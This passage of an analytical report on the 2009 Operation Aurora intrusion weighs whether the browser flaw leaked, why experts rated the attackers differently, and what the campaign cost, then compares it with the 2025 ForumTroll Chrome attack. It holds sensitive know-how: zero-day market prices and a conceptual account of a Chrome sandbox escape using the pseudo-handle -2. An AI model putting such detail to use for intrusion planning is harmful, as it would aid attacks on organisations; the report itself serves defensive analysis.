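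At about 6% a year, it's tempting to conclude that a coincidence was unlikely and a leak therefore probable. But people are asking about this flaw only because attackers used it. By early September Microsoft was holding reports of six flaws in Internet Explorer that could run code. If each had a 5.76% chance of being found by someone else within a year, independently of the others, the chance that this would happen to at least one was

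1 − (1 − 0.0576)^6 ≈ 30%.

Over 148 days the same rate gives about 13%. Both figures are only illustrative, because Ablon and Bogart measured how often other people disclosed an attacker's secret flaws, not how often attackers find flaws that someone has reported. The figures also cover only one browser in one season. Microsoft received reports about many products every year, so it should have expected attackers to find a reported flaw occasionally, even if its records never leaked.

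The bulletin contains signs that researchers' findings overlapped. Microsoft credited both Lostmon Lords and Brett Moore with reporting CVE-2010-0027, apparently separately. Twelve days before BugSec's report, Microsoft had also received a report of CVE-2010-0248 from Peter Vreugdenhil, who later broke into Internet Explorer 8 at the hacking contest. The flaw he reported was closely related to the one used in Aurora. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Internet Explorer item Object Memory Corruption Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2010) describes it as a use-after-free that a script could trigger by copying page elements. So in the same summer, at least two people were finding errors in how the browser copied objects, and a third could easily have been looking there too.

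The coding mistakes that Chappell found in the exploit are also mild evidence against a leak from Microsoft, since someone with the company's internal analysis would have been less likely to make them. A thief who copied only BugSec's report might still have made them, depending on how much detail it contained.

A podcast has claimed that work on the exploit began in April 2009. If so, the attackers had the flaw four months before BugSec reported it and could not have learned of it from a leak of that report. The claim is unconfirmed and has no known primary source, so it is too weak to base an estimate on.

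The attackers more likely found the flaw independently or bought it than learned of it through a leak, which would have required another break-in or an informant. There is no evidence of either. A minimum estimate should therefore include the cost of finding or buying one flaw, but not secret access to Microsoft.

Whether the attackers knew about BugSec's report also affects what the attack reveals about their determination. Ablon and Bogart estimate that a zero-day exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else discloses the flaw. If the attackers didn't know about the report, they would have thought they were risking an exploit that might work for years, which would support Sergey Brin's view that they badly wanted Google's secrets. In fact, Microsoft's planned patch would have closed the flaw about eight weeks after Google noticed the intrusion. If the attackers had read the report,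 they would have known that the exploit would soon lose its value, so they had much less to lose by using it.

### The 2026 listing

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2026, citing "evidence of active exploitation" for all seven flaws in that day's notice.

The GCVE record adds little. It lists the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown and includes a warning that the product may no longer receive support. It rates the evidence of successful exploitation at 80% confidence, but cites CISA's catalogue as the source, so this isn't independent confirmation. It also includes a score of 0.89 from EPSS, a statistical model that predicts whether attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so the score isn't evidence that anyone has observed an attack.

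It therefore remains unclear whether anyone exploited this flaw in 2026. An attacker would have needed a target still running an unpatched version of Internet Explorer, but would not have had to pay for the exploit.

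## Why experts disagreed about the attackers' skill

Within two months of Google's announcement, one security company called Aurora the most sophisticated attack on specific corporations in years, and another called it more amateur than average. Most of the experts had studied only one part of the attack, and the company that called it amateur had included other attackers' malware in its analysis.

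### The verdicts of early 2010

Google called the attack "highly sophisticated and targeted" on 12 January. It knew more about the intrusion than any outsider, but it published no technical evidence for that description.

McAfee's George Kurtz was impressed mainly by the attack's planning rather than its code. CNET's *McAfee* (2010) quotes him calling it the "largest and most sophisticated" attack on specific corporations that he had seen in years. But he added that McAfee saw many attacks combining complex malware with zero-day exploits. According to iTnews' *McAfee CTO*, this one stood out to him because it was targeted and coordinated, and apparently aimed at core intellectual property.

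By April, Kurtz's chief executive, Dave DeWalt, was less impressed. Jackson (2010) reports in *Cyber criminals get sloppy in recent attacks* that DeWalt still considered the attacks sophisticated and highly coordinated, but also "pretty sloppy". The intruders had left malware behind, and investigators had identified some of the servers that received the stolen files. Hydraq could uninstall itself and clear event logs, so the operators either did not bother to clean up or were discovered before they could.

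Symantec had already objected to the excitement in January. Its *Trojan.Hydraq* (2010), subtitled "Typhoon in a Teacup", pointed out that Hydraq's programmers had copied some code from online sources and taken the entire VNC screen viewer. Symantec considered only the browser exploit sophisticated, and thought the attackers had probably found even that flaw with the help of a similar earlier disclosure. Symantec competed with McAfee and had some reason to play down its rival's claims, but its evidence about the code was specific and other analysts could check it.

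An analyst at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin rejected McAfee's claim that the attack was a turning point. He wrote in SANS's *The rights and wrongs of the Google hack* that defence companies had been asking antivirus firms for help with such attacks for at least five years.

Stamos, whose firm had worked inside several victims' networks, also found nothing particularly new. But he thought the attackers' skill, patience and tenacity were far beyond what most companies could handle.

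### Damballa's study of the servers

Damballa sold tools for detecting botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's control. In early March it published a 31-page report that treated Aurora as a botnet. *Google Attack Performed by 'Amateur' Botnet* (Prince, 2010) quotes Gunter Ollmann, Damballa's vice president of research, calling the attack "more amateur than average".

Damballa's researchers mostly studied the attack from outside the victims' computers. They examined the registration of the command-and-control servers' domain names and DNS records showing which computers had looked them up. The company's products also intercepted malware on its way into customers' networks.

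The earliest dynamic DNS name the researchers found dated from 13 July 2009, and they believed the operators began testing the botnet that month. The name was then inactive until computers in Google's network began looking it up. The earliest lookups came from the Hangzhou region of China, with some from Beijing. The researchers counted infected systems in at least seven countries by mid-December and in 22 by the time of Google's announcement.

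Damballa also found many MX lookups, which are requests for the address of a mail server. About 99% came from Google's US network, and they followed no daily pattern, which suggested that a program made them automatically. Damballa inferred that the attackers were stealing data only from the United States. This inference is doubtful because programs normally make MX lookups to send email, whereas Hydraq connected directly to its own server and had no known email function. Other software may have made these requests.

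Ollmann's case for calling the operators amateurs rested partly on the malware. Damballa found that they had deployed two families of fake antivirus software before Hydraq, with some overlap. Dark Reading (2010) reports that the coding styles of the three main families differed enough to suggest different authors. Damballa considered this normal, since most botnet operators buy their malware from contractors or use construction kits. The way the servers moved around also looked to Ollmann like a business, so he thought the operators had probably delivered Hydraq for a fee.

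He also pointed to the attackers' use of dynamic DNS. He said that only amateurs still used it and that it had been out of fashion for at least five years because police could trace it.

That argument holds only if the attackers feared the police as much as a professional criminal would. A group that expected its own government to protect it, or expected governments not to cooperate, had less reason to avoid a free and convenient service. The choice of dynamic DNS is therefore poor evidence of what the attackers could build.

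### McAfee's correction

On 30 March McAfee announced that its original research had wrongly linked several files to Aurora. Network World's *McAfee* (2010) lists jucheck.exe, zf32.dll, AdobeUpdateManager.exe and msconfig32.sys. These files belonged to a botnet aimed at Vietnamese computer users. McAfee had investigated more than a dozen companies hit by Aurora and found this botnet on four of their networks. Dmitri Alperovitch, McAfee's head of threat research, admitted that it took his team "a little while" to realise that the botnet and Aurora were unrelated.

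The botnet's operators broke into the website of the Vietnamese Professionals Society and replaced a keyboard driver there with an infected copy (The Register, *Google frets over Vietnam hacktivist botnet*, 2010). They then emailed people a link to the site. Google estimated that the malware may have affected tens of thousands of people (Claburn, *Google*, 2010). The operators spied on some of the infected computers' owners and used the machines to flood dissidents' blogs with traffic, particularly blogs opposing bauxite mining in Vietnam.

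McAfee had an interest in this correction, because removing crude malware from the sample made its original verdict look better. But *Vecebot Trojan Analysis*, published in October 2010 by another security firm, SecureWorks, also stated that the Vietnamese malware had no relation to Aurora's code.

Damballa's own figures help explain the mix-up. Ollmann estimated that 5 to 7% of the computers in an average company were infected with malware, or 500 to 700 machines in a company with 10,000. According to Threatpost, McAfee told Ollmann that Aurora had compromised only four or five dozen computers at about two dozen companies, or roughly two per company. An investigator who collected every suspicious file on such a network would therefore collect mostly malware unrelated to Aurora. Damballa benefited from a high estimate, but even a tenth of Ollmann's figure would leave 50 to 70 unrelated infections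 at a company of that size.

### How much of Damballa's verdict survives

Alperovitch said Damballa had analysed the Vietnamese attack without realising it. Ollmann's reply, published the day after the correction, shows a wider problem. Before January, Damballa tracked four separate criminal groups, which it distinguished by their servers, malware and past methods. The classification it later published was worse. Damballa merged the groups only because McAfee's list seemed to connect them and customers wanted to see "Operation Aurora" as a label in its product.

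Only one of the four groups used the single server name that McAfee still attributed to Aurora. Ollmann called this narrower attack "Aurora Lite" and conceded it was probably one of the more sophisticated campaigns in the original collection. But he wanted more evidence before calling it highly sophisticated, because he saw similar attacks every day and professional criminals generally used malware with more features than Hydraq. He also acknowledged that Damballa did not focus on examining victims' computers, comparing its work to tracking the getaway van rather than what happened inside the bank.

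Ollmann's view of the tools holds up well, since Symantec analyzed Hydraq's code and reached much the same conclusion, and the servers were cheap and ordinary. The claims about an amateur criminal team do not hold up, because the evidence for them came from treating four groups as one. That evidence included the fake antivirus programs, the code written by different people, the spread to 22 countries and the delivery for a fee. The earlier reports, which Ollmann insisted were still correct, accurately describe several botnets but not the attack on Google.

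The July registration is harder to judge. It fits the malicious PDF that Symantec saw that month, and McAfee thought the Vietnamese botnet began later, in late 2009. But the domain could have belonged to another of the four groups. Researchers should not use it to date the start of Aurora unless someone connects it to the server that McAfee kept on its list.

### How to spot a mixed sample

Damballa noticed the different coding styles but took them as a sign that the operators had bought their malware. This was reasonable, since buying tools is common, but it did not explain what connected the malware families. McAfee had a firm link between Aurora's own files, because two of the programs contained the "aurora" file path from a developer's computer, as Datamation reported. An assessor should look for such a link before adding a file to the sample, because finding two programs on the same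 network is not enough to connect them.

The difference in intended victims should also have raised doubts that the Vietnamese malware was part of Aurora. McAfee had described Aurora as a very concentrated attack on specific targets, and Kurtz later said it was aimed at engineers and quality assurance developers. Fake antivirus software and a Vietnamese keyboard driver are ways of reaching many ordinary users. If the Vietnamese malware had been a regular part of Aurora, McAfee should have found it at most of the more than a dozen victims, but found it at only four.

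McAfee also found that the Vietnamese botnet and Aurora used different servers. CRN's *Google* reports that the botnet had about a dozen, which its operators reached mainly from addresses in Vietnam. This alone does not prove that different attackers were responsible. The Belfer Center paper describes Project Sauron, a spying toolkit whose operators used different infrastructure for each target to keep investigators from connecting their operations. In this case, however, the victims and the code also suggested different attackers, and the three together are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

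### Different parts of the attack, different standards

Even with a clean sample, the experts would have rated the attackers' skill differently, because they were assessing different work and comparing it with different things.

| Expert | What the verdict mainly graded | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Choice of victims and coordination | Earlier attacks on commercial companies |
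| Symantec | The backdoor | Other malware |
| Damballa | Servers and malware, from four groups | Professional criminals' botnets |
| Stamos | The intruders' work inside the network | What most companies can defend against |

These judgments are largely compatible. Patient attackers can use an ordinary backdoor and free server names, and an attack can be new to a software company but familiar to a defence contractor.

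The experts disagreed about how long the attack lasted. McAfee's staff described it to Ollmann as a rapid, in-and-out operation, but Stamos described intruders who waited patiently for an administrator's password. Within weeks, DeWalt called the attack alarming because the malware had stayed in place for so long, and Jackson put the number of breached companies at 100 to 150. These accounts may refer to different sets of victims.

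Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same duration. Ollmann thought a quick attack sounded like a standard criminal hack, but the Belfer Center paper treats speed as a likely sign of experience. An assessor should therefore record how long the intruders stayed, and at which companies, before using that to judge their skill.

### Whether a zero-day means a state

Several people inferred from the attackers' methods that a government was responsible. Gary Elliott, a cyberwarfare specialist quoted in The Washington Times (2010), argued that very few places could carry out such sophisticated and coordinated attacks, and that a large military or intelligence agency must be behind them. According to the newspaper, investigators also concluded that the attackers had adapted their software to each company's network, and they took this as a sign of state sponsorship.

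The zero-day alone is weak evidence that a state was behind the attack. Kurtz said McAfee saw many attacks with zero-days. BugSec found this flaw, so a criminal group could have found or bought it too.

A zero-day is still evidence. How much it should change an assessor's mind depends on how much more often states use one than other attackers do:

odds of a state afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of states' attacks with a zero-day ÷ share of other attackers' attacks with one).

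Suppose, for illustration, that states carry out one in five targeted attacks on companies, and that they use a zero-day in 20% of their attacks while other attackers use one in 5%. A zero-day would then raise the probability that a state was responsible from 20% to 50%, so an assessor who blamed a state for every attack that used one would be wrong half the time.

The inference is stronger when very few groups could have built the tool. The Belfer Center paper describes malware that hid in the built-in software of hard drives from a dozen leading manufacturers and survived a complete wipe of the disk. The malware's makers were probably part of the US National Security Agency. Many more groups could have built an exploit for Internet Explorer 6.

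None of this makes it unlikely that the Chinese government was involved. A US official told The Washington Times that the US government could link the attack to Chinese state bodies with some confidence, but gave no details. That claim may rest on intelligence unrelated to the exploit.

### Whether simple malware means an amateur

Ollmann made the opposite mistake when he inferred the operators' skill from the quality of their tools. Capable attackers often have good reasons to use simple tools. According to the Belfer Center paper, using public or basic tools saves money and training, makes the attacker harder to identify, and keeps the attacker's best tools from being discovered. Researchers believe, for example, that the group behind the hard-drive malware used it only five times.

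Other espionage campaigns fit this pattern, including Titan Rain, which used the common backdoors that Stewart described. *Revealed*, McAfee's study of a campaign it called Operation Shady RAT, counted 71 compromised organisations, including six parts of the US federal government. McAfee's generic antivirus signatures had been detecting that malware for years.

Even the Vietnamese botnet's crude code doesn't establish that its operators were amateurs. According to an essay by Ethan Zuckerman that Viet Tan (2010) republished, McAfee called the code common and much less sophisticated than Aurora's, but suspected that the operators had some allegiance to the Vietnamese government. SecureWorks found no solid evidence of such a connection. Zuckerman thought criminals, nationalists or contractors could equally have run the botnet, and that governments would try to make their attacks look like crime.

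Simple malware is better evidence of low skill when its simplicity makes the attack fail, or when the operators clearly misunderstand the network they are in. The Belfer Center paper gives the example of intruders who wiped computers at the Sands casino company in 2014 but knew its network so poorly that their destructive code did not spread as far as it could have. Hydraq's weaknesses eventually helped investigators find it, but it had already got past the victims' antivirus software, so the attackers had little reason to build anything more elaborate.

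## Estimating what the campaign required

The campaign involved six kinds of work: researching targets, obtaining the browser exploit, supplying the backdoor, running servers, operating inside the victims' networks, and analyzing what was stolen. Only the exploit had anything like a market price. Any estimate for the rest has to start from guesses about how many people did the work and for how long.

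### What a browser exploit cost around 2009

The fullest account of the exploit market before Aurora is *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007), by Charlie Miller, a former US National Security Agency employee who had tried to sell two exploits. It collects price estimates from researchers, brokers and the press. The researcher H.D. Moore put an Internet Explorer exploit at $60,000 to $120,000. David Maynor, a researcher at SecureWorks, put a "weaponized" (ready-to-use) exploit at $20,000 to $30,000. He also estimated that the two main bug-buying programmes, which pass flaws on to the software's maker, paid $2,000 to $10,000. Miller concluded from such figures that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000.

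Miller's own sales show why the range was so wide. In 2006 he offered a Linux exploit to US government agencies. One offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. The following year he tried to help an acquaintance sell a PowerPoint flaw, which he guessed was worth $20,000 to a company or $50,000 to a government. The offers started at $5,000, and he had settled on $12,000 when he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw.

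In February 2010, just after Aurora, the American company Endgame Systems offered subscribers 25 zero-day exploits a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each, according to *The Known Unknowns* (Frei, 2013). Two years later, Forbes published *Shopping For Zero-Days* (Greenberg, 2012), which included a price chart based on conversations with people in the trade. The chart's range for Chrome or Internet Explorer was $80,000 to $200,000, according to an anonymous compilation, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026).

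The 2012 prices are probably too high for the Aurora exploit. Greenberg's chart gives prices for an exclusive sale of an exploit that works on the newest version of the software. The Aurora exploit worked reliably only on a browser two versions out of date and could not get past DEP or a sandbox. The market was also still growing in 2012, as Schneier (2012) observed in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*.

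List prices also tend to exceed what buyers pay. The chart listed exploits for browser plug-ins such as Flash at $40,000 to $100,000. According to the compilation, leaked emails show that the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $45,000 for each of three Flash exploits between 2013 and 2015. The seller kept the right to sell them to others, which would have lowered the price. A Chinese buyer might have paid even less. A broker known as the Grugq told Greenberg that prices in China were "very depressed" because so many hackers there sold only to their own government.

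A reasonable range for the Aurora exploit is therefore $20,000 to $120,000, from the bottom of Maynor's estimate to the top of Moore's.

The attackers could also have built the exploit themselves. In the private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit and finished 71% of exploits within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. Researchers told them that finding a flaw generally took longer than exploiting it, but the data did not include that time. If a specialist spent one to five months finding this flaw and another month writing the exploit, the work took two to six person-months, which would cost $6,000 to $60,000 at the wages assumed below. Building was therefore probably cheaper than buying for a group that already employed such a specialist, although a search for a flaw can fail.

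Buying an exploit took time and contacts as well as money. The broker Adriel Desautels told Miller that a sale usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Miller believed his Linux sale went through only because he had personal contacts, who also gave the buyer some reason to trust him. A newcomer with $100,000 would first have had to find a willing seller.

### Assumptions and costs

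The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. One month of one person's work cost $3,000 in the low case and $10,000 in the high case. The lower figure is meant to cover a Chinese salary and overheads in 2009, and the higher one a well-paid specialist in any country.
2. The attackers used one zero-day and paid a market price for it.
3. Hydraq took one programmer a month, or two programmers three months each.
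4. Servers cost $100 a month for three months, or $500 a month for six.
5. Choosing and researching the employees took one person a week for each company, or a month.
6. The work inside each company's network took one person-month, or two people three months each.
7. Analysing what the attackers stole from each company took one person two weeks, or six person-months.
8. Every company received the same treatment.

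The estimate leaves out managers, training, office space and attacks that failed.

| Work | Low | High | How the cost grows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit | $20,000 | $120,000 | Shared by all victims | Sourced: estimates published in 2007 |
| Backdoor | $3,000 | $60,000 | Shared by all victims | Assumed, from the features of the code |
| Servers | $300 | $3,000 | Shared by all victims | Assumed |
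| Research on targets | $750 | $10,000 | Repeated for each victim | Assumed |
| Operators inside the network | $3,000 | $60,000 | Repeated for each victim | Assumed |
| Analysis of stolen material | $1,500 | $60,000 | Repeated for each victim | Assumed |
| **Shared costs (F)** | **$23,300** | **$183,000** | | |
| **Costs per victim (v)** | **$5,250** | **$130,000** | | |

The amounts are less certain than the division between resources the attackers could share across companies and work they had to repeat. A handful of servers could receive data from every company, but the attackers had to repeat most of the steps in Stamos's pattern at each company.

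The operators' line is the hardest to judge. The low figure is based on the assumption of one operator watching several companies while waiting for administrators to log in, and the high figure on that of two people dedicated solely to each company.

### One victim and 22 victims

Google's count of more than twenty other victims means at least 21, or 22 with Google itself. With the formula F + n × v, the totals are:

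| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one victim | $23,300 + $5,250 = **$28,550** | $183,000 + $130,000 = **$313,000** |
| Cost of 22 victims | $23,300 + 22 × $5,250 = **$138,800** | $183,000 + 22 × $130,000 = **$3,043,000** |
| Labour for one victim | 2.75 person-months | 19 person-months |
| Labour for 22 victims | 39.5 person-months | 292 person-months |

The labour figures exclude the exploit, since the attackers are assumed to have bought it.

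The true cost is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because that would require all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric mean, a common midpoint for a range this wide, is about $650,000 for the campaign and $95,000 for a single victim.

Going from one company to 22 changes the number of people needed more than it changes the money. Over the second half of 2009, attacking one company would have taken one person working half-time in the low case, or about three people working full-time in the high case. Attacking 22 companies would have taken about seven to 49 people. A talented individual with savings could have attacked one company, at least on the low assumptions, but attacking 22 would have required a team and someone to assign people to companies.

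The exploit accounts for 70% of the low total and 38% of the high total for one victim, but only 14% and 4% for 22 victims. Pricing it at $250,000, the top of Miller's range, would raise the high total for the campaign by only about 4%. Including the July PDF attack would add a second zero-day. Greenberg's chart, as the compilation gives it, implies $5,000 to $30,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit, or up to $100,000 if the seller priced it as a Flash exploit.

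Assumption 8 has a much larger effect. McAfee's count of four or five dozen infected computers at about two dozen companies suggests that the intruders did not get far at many of the companies. If they researched employees at all 22 companies but worked in depth at only five, the high total falls from $3 million to about $1 million. If one group attacked all hundred companies that Stamos mentioned as possible targets, and treated them alike, the range becomes $550,000 to $13 million.

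A Chinese contractor's prices provide a rough check on the estimate for Aurora, which averages $6,300 to $138,000 for each of 22 victims. According to the anonymous compilation, files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a company that broke into computers for Chinese state agencies, show that it charged $55,000 for compromising Vietnam's economy ministry and $10,000 to $75,000 for an email inbox. These prices include profit and date from more than a decade after Aurora, so they show only that the estimate is of a plausible size.

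The table omits some of what the attackers needed, including language skills, somebody who could make use of a stolen password system, and a place to live where the police would not arrest them. A group in China working for the government, or tolerated by it, had that protection for free, while one in California could hardly have bought it.

### Eight zero-days and one group

In *The Elderwood Project*, published in September 2012, Symantec analysts O'Gorman and McDonald argued that the group that had attacked Google went on to run similar campaigns, and they attributed eight zero-days to it. The first was the Internet Explorer flaw used in Aurora. Three flaws in Adobe Flash Player followed in 2011, and four more in 2012: two in Flash, one in Internet Explorer and one in a Microsoft component that processes XML, a common data format. The analysts counted only about eight serious zero-days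 used by any attackers in 2011, so this group's three would have been more than a third of that year's total.

The attackers delivered the exploits by email and through watering hole attacks, in which they broke into websites their targets were likely to visit and added exploits to the pages. One such site belonged to Amnesty International in Hong Kong. The most frequent targets were suppliers to defence companies, followed by human rights groups and other non-governmental organisations.

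O'Gorman and McDonald found that the attackers reused two components:

- **A document kit.** This tool apparently combined a harmless document, an exploit and a backdoor into one malicious file. The analysts inferred that it existed from documents that the attackers had encoded in the same way but loaded with different backdoors.
- **A shared Flash file.** The file prepared the browser's memory and fetched the backdoor, so a new exploit needed only the code that triggered the flaw. The attackers used the same file with three different flaws. In some attacks one of its parameters had the name "Elderwood", which gave the study its title.

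Once the attackers had built these components, each new zero-day required less work, and people who could not write an exploit could use one.

The analysts inferred from this reuse that skilled researchers wrote the exploits, built the kit and broke into websites, while less skilled "attack operators" chose the targets, delivered the exploits and then moved through the victims' networks looking for useful data. O'Gorman and McDonald thought the work inside a network took much less technical skill than the initial break-in.

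Nobody observed these two teams, and one versatile team could have left the same traces. But the division is plausible because there are signs that Hydraq's programmers built its control system for others to use. The division also suggests that the operators cost less than the $10,000 a month in the high case, since patient operators are not necessarily expensive.

The analysts wrote that only a state, a group with a state's support or a large criminal organisation could identify, acquire and analyse so much information, but they gave no figures for the amount of data or the number of people. For Aurora's 22 victims, analysis costs $33,000 in the low case and $1.3 million in the high case, either of which a medium-sized company could afford. Analysis could still have required a large organisation if the attackers tried to read everything they took from every victim over three years, but they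 may have searched only for a few valuable items.

### How the study linked Hydraq to the later attacks

The link to Aurora rests mainly on how programmers had obfuscated the code, or rearranged it to make it harder to read. The analysts started with a backdoor that attackers had installed through one of the 2012 Flash flaws. A backdoor installed through a 2012 Internet Explorer flaw had the same obfuscation, and so did Hydraq.

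The evidence connecting the 2012 attacks to one another is much stronger. Backdoors installed through different exploits contacted the same servers, and some hacked websites hosted one exploit and later another. The attackers also used similar encryption and installed the same family of backdoor through several of the flaws. O'Gorman and McDonald do not report any such links to Hydraq.

They hedged the connection to Hydraq with "we believe", and conceded that they had not conclusively connected the 2012 exploits with those of 2011. They linked those two years partly by timing, since both waves came between about April and August. The browser attack on Google came in December, outside that period, although the PDF attack of July 2009 would fit.

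Shared obfuscation is evidence of a connection, especially if the method was rare, but the study neither describes the method nor reports how often other programmers used it. Programmers can also copy a technique or buy a tool that applies it. The connection can reasonably be considered more likely than not, but the evidence is too weak to add eight zero-days to the estimate of what Aurora required.

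### What repetition adds

A group can get one zero-day by luck, such as when a programmer stumbles on a flaw or a friend offers to sell one. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a steady supply.

Suppose that a group with no regular source comes across a usable zero-day once every five years on average, and that the finds are random and independent. Over three years it should expect m = 0.6 of them. The probability of at least k finds is

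P(at least k) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) × m^i ÷ i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

This gives a 45% chance of at least one find, but only about a one-in-four-million chance of eight or more. The rate of one find in five years is only an illustration.

Symantec noticed this group because it had used so many exploits, so the calculation should allow for every group that might have stood out in the same way. With 100 such groups, the chance that any of them would reach eight is still only about one in 40,000. That chance rises to about 70% if each group finds one zero-day a year on average, but a group that finds them at that rate already has a regular source.

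The assumption of independence is weaker. A researcher who learns to find one kind of mistake in Flash may soon find several more, so a short run of similar flaws is less surprising than the formula implies. This could explain some of the Flash exploits.

The timing of the zero-days is better evidence of an organised supply. In spring 2012, three appeared within about a month, each becoming active as soon as defenders had identified the one before. The attackers must have had the later exploits ready, or been able to get them very quickly. Somebody had to pay for exploits in advance, keep them secret and decide when to use each one.

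The money involved was still modest. At $20,000 to $120,000 each, eight exploits would have cost between $160,000 and $960,000 over almost three years. Endgame offered more than three times as many for $2.5 million in a single year. A wealthy beginner could have paid for eight exploits, but the repetition suggests a lasting organisation, with people who find or buy exploits, people who package them and people who use them.

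The number of Aurora's victims supports a similar conclusion, independently of the Elderwood study. Under the low assumptions, breaking into 22 companies took at least 39.5 person-months, regardless of how the attackers obtained the exploit.

### Shared suppliers and merged groups

Several groups may have bought from the same supplier. Frei estimated that half a dozen specialist firms could together offer more than 100 exploits a year. Some of these firms restricted their sales to certain countries or governments, but Frei thought a determined buyer could buy through an intermediary. A supplier could also have provided the document kit and the Flash file. In that case, the "researchers" in O'Gorman and McDonald's division of labour would be a separate business selling to the "operators".

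Shared servers are some evidence against the explanation that independent groups bought from the same supplier, since such groups have good reasons to keep their stolen data apart. However, the supplier could have rented out servers as well. A shared supplier would have little effect on the total for Aurora, because the estimate already includes the price of buying the exploit. It would greatly affect how much skill an assessor should attribute to the intruders, who may have been competent network operators unable to find a software flaw themselves.

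The analysts may also have merged several groups into one, as Damballa and McAfee did with Aurora's malware in early 2010. Two of the 12 names on the study's list of associated malware are generic labels for packed programs, which are little help in identifying who made them. Symantec had a commercial reason to prefer one formidable adversary with "seemingly an unlimited number" of zero-days. If the eight exploits belonged to three or four groups, each had only two or three, and luck or an occasional purchase is again a reasonable explanation.

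The same doubt applies to Aurora's victims, because Google did not publish the evidence that connected the other companies to its own intruders. If two groups with the same tools had each attacked 11 companies and paid the shared costs separately, each would have spent between $81,000 and $1.6 million and needed between three and 25 people for six months.

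## Adjusting the estimate for modern browsers, exploit prices and AI tools

In 2009, one flaw in an old browser was enough to take over an office computer, and the exploit for it probably cost between $20,000 and $120,000. An attacker seeking the same access through an up-to-date browser in 2026 usually needs at least two flaws and can expect to pay about 25 times as much. Much of the rest of the work has become cheaper because AI systems can do some of it.

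### Operation ForumTroll, a modern parallel

The closest recent parallel to Aurora is a spying campaign against Russian organisations in March 2025. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the campaign, describes it in an early report, *Operation ForumTroll*. The attackers emailed staff at media outlets, universities and government bodies an invitation to the Primakov Readings, a forum for academics and other experts. Each email contained a personalised link that soon expired. Opening the link in Google's Chrome browser was enough to infect the computer.

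The personal links let the attackers track who had clicked. Their short life also hampered investigators, who found only a redirect to the forum's real website when they tried the address later. Kaspersky had recorded most of the first wave, however, and a fuller study, Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori*, reconstructs the chain:

1. A small script checked the visitor. It made the browser do a calculation on the graphics processor, probably to screen out mail servers that open links automatically to test them.
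2. If the visitor passed, the attackers' server supplied a key. The script used it to decrypt the next stage, which the attackers had hidden in requests for an ordinary-looking script library and font files.
3. That stage was presumably an exploit that ran code inside Chrome. Kaspersky never obtained it.
4. A second exploit got the attackers out of Chrome's sandbox.
5. Their code then installed a loader, which ran a backdoor that Kaspersky named LeetAgent.

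The fourth step has no counterpart in Aurora. Chrome handles web pages in sandboxed processes that can do little to the computer, while a more privileged process manages them and passes resources between them. Windows programs refer to such resources by numbers called handles, and a few special numbers have a fixed meaning. For example, −2 means "the thread that is running now". A thread is one sequence of instructions that a process is carrying out.

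The attackers' code sent −2 from the sandbox through the privileged process and back. On the way, the privileged process turned the number into a real handle to its own thread. The attackers could use that handle to pause the thread, change what it would do next and restart it, which gave them control outside the sandbox. Chrome's programmers had guarded against −1 but overlooked −2. Firefox's programmers found a similar mistake in their own browser soon afterwards.

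LeetAgent also improved on Hydraq's weak points. It used real HTTPS to reach its servers, most of which the attackers ran on infrastructure from Fastly, a large cloud company. The attackers made Windows load their malware by changing a setting in the employee's own part of the registry, which does not require administrator rights. Removing those rights from staff, as Stamos advised after Aurora, would not have prevented this.

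Kaspersky was at first confident, based on the attackers' sophistication, that a state-sponsored group was responsible. Later it found code in the exploit and the loader that matched Dante, a commercial spyware product from the Italian company Memento Labs. Memento Labs used to be Hacking Team, which paid about $40,000 each for Flash exploits a decade earlier. The operators could still have worked for a state, since Hacking Team sold to governments, but they may have relied on a supplier to break out of Chrome. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *memento labs alleged spyware use in belarus and russia* quotes a TechCrunch report in which the company implied that it had fewer than 100 customers. Those customers may include groups that could not have found the Chrome flaw themselves.

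### Fewer browser zero-days

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google's threat researchers, counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that had no public patch when attackers used it, so the Aurora flaw would have qualified. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight, a historic low.

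The researchers think browser makers' defences are working. They also say attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks probably went uncounted. Browser zero-days are also a narrow category. In one attack chain that Charrier and colleagues describe, the attackers used flaws in Chrome, a graphics library and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Only the first is clearly a browser flaw, although the whole attack started in the browser. The share of attacks that begin with a web page may therefore be higher than the share of zero-days that are browser flaws.

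Longer chains are a good sign that the sandbox has made attacks harder. Each of the sandbox escapes from 2025 that Google's team analysed depended on a component of a particular operating system or device, so none worked against the sandbox in general. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026, the researcher Orange Tsai needed four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Edge, Windows 11 and AI Tools Fall at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*.

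Browser makers have also tried to make use-after-free bugs, the type used in Aurora, harder to exploit. Chrome's MiraclePtr protection prevents a freed block of memory from being reused while pointers to it remain. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a use-after-free bug covered by MiraclePtr has not counted as a security issue since Chrome 128, and a researcher who bypasses the protection can earn $100,115. But Google enabled MiraclePtr only outside the processes that draw web pages. The Aurora flaw was in page-drawing code, so a similar bug in Chrome could still let an attacker run code inside the sandbox. Use-after-free and other memory errors still made up roughly 35% of the zero-days in Google's count.

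### What a browser exploit costs now

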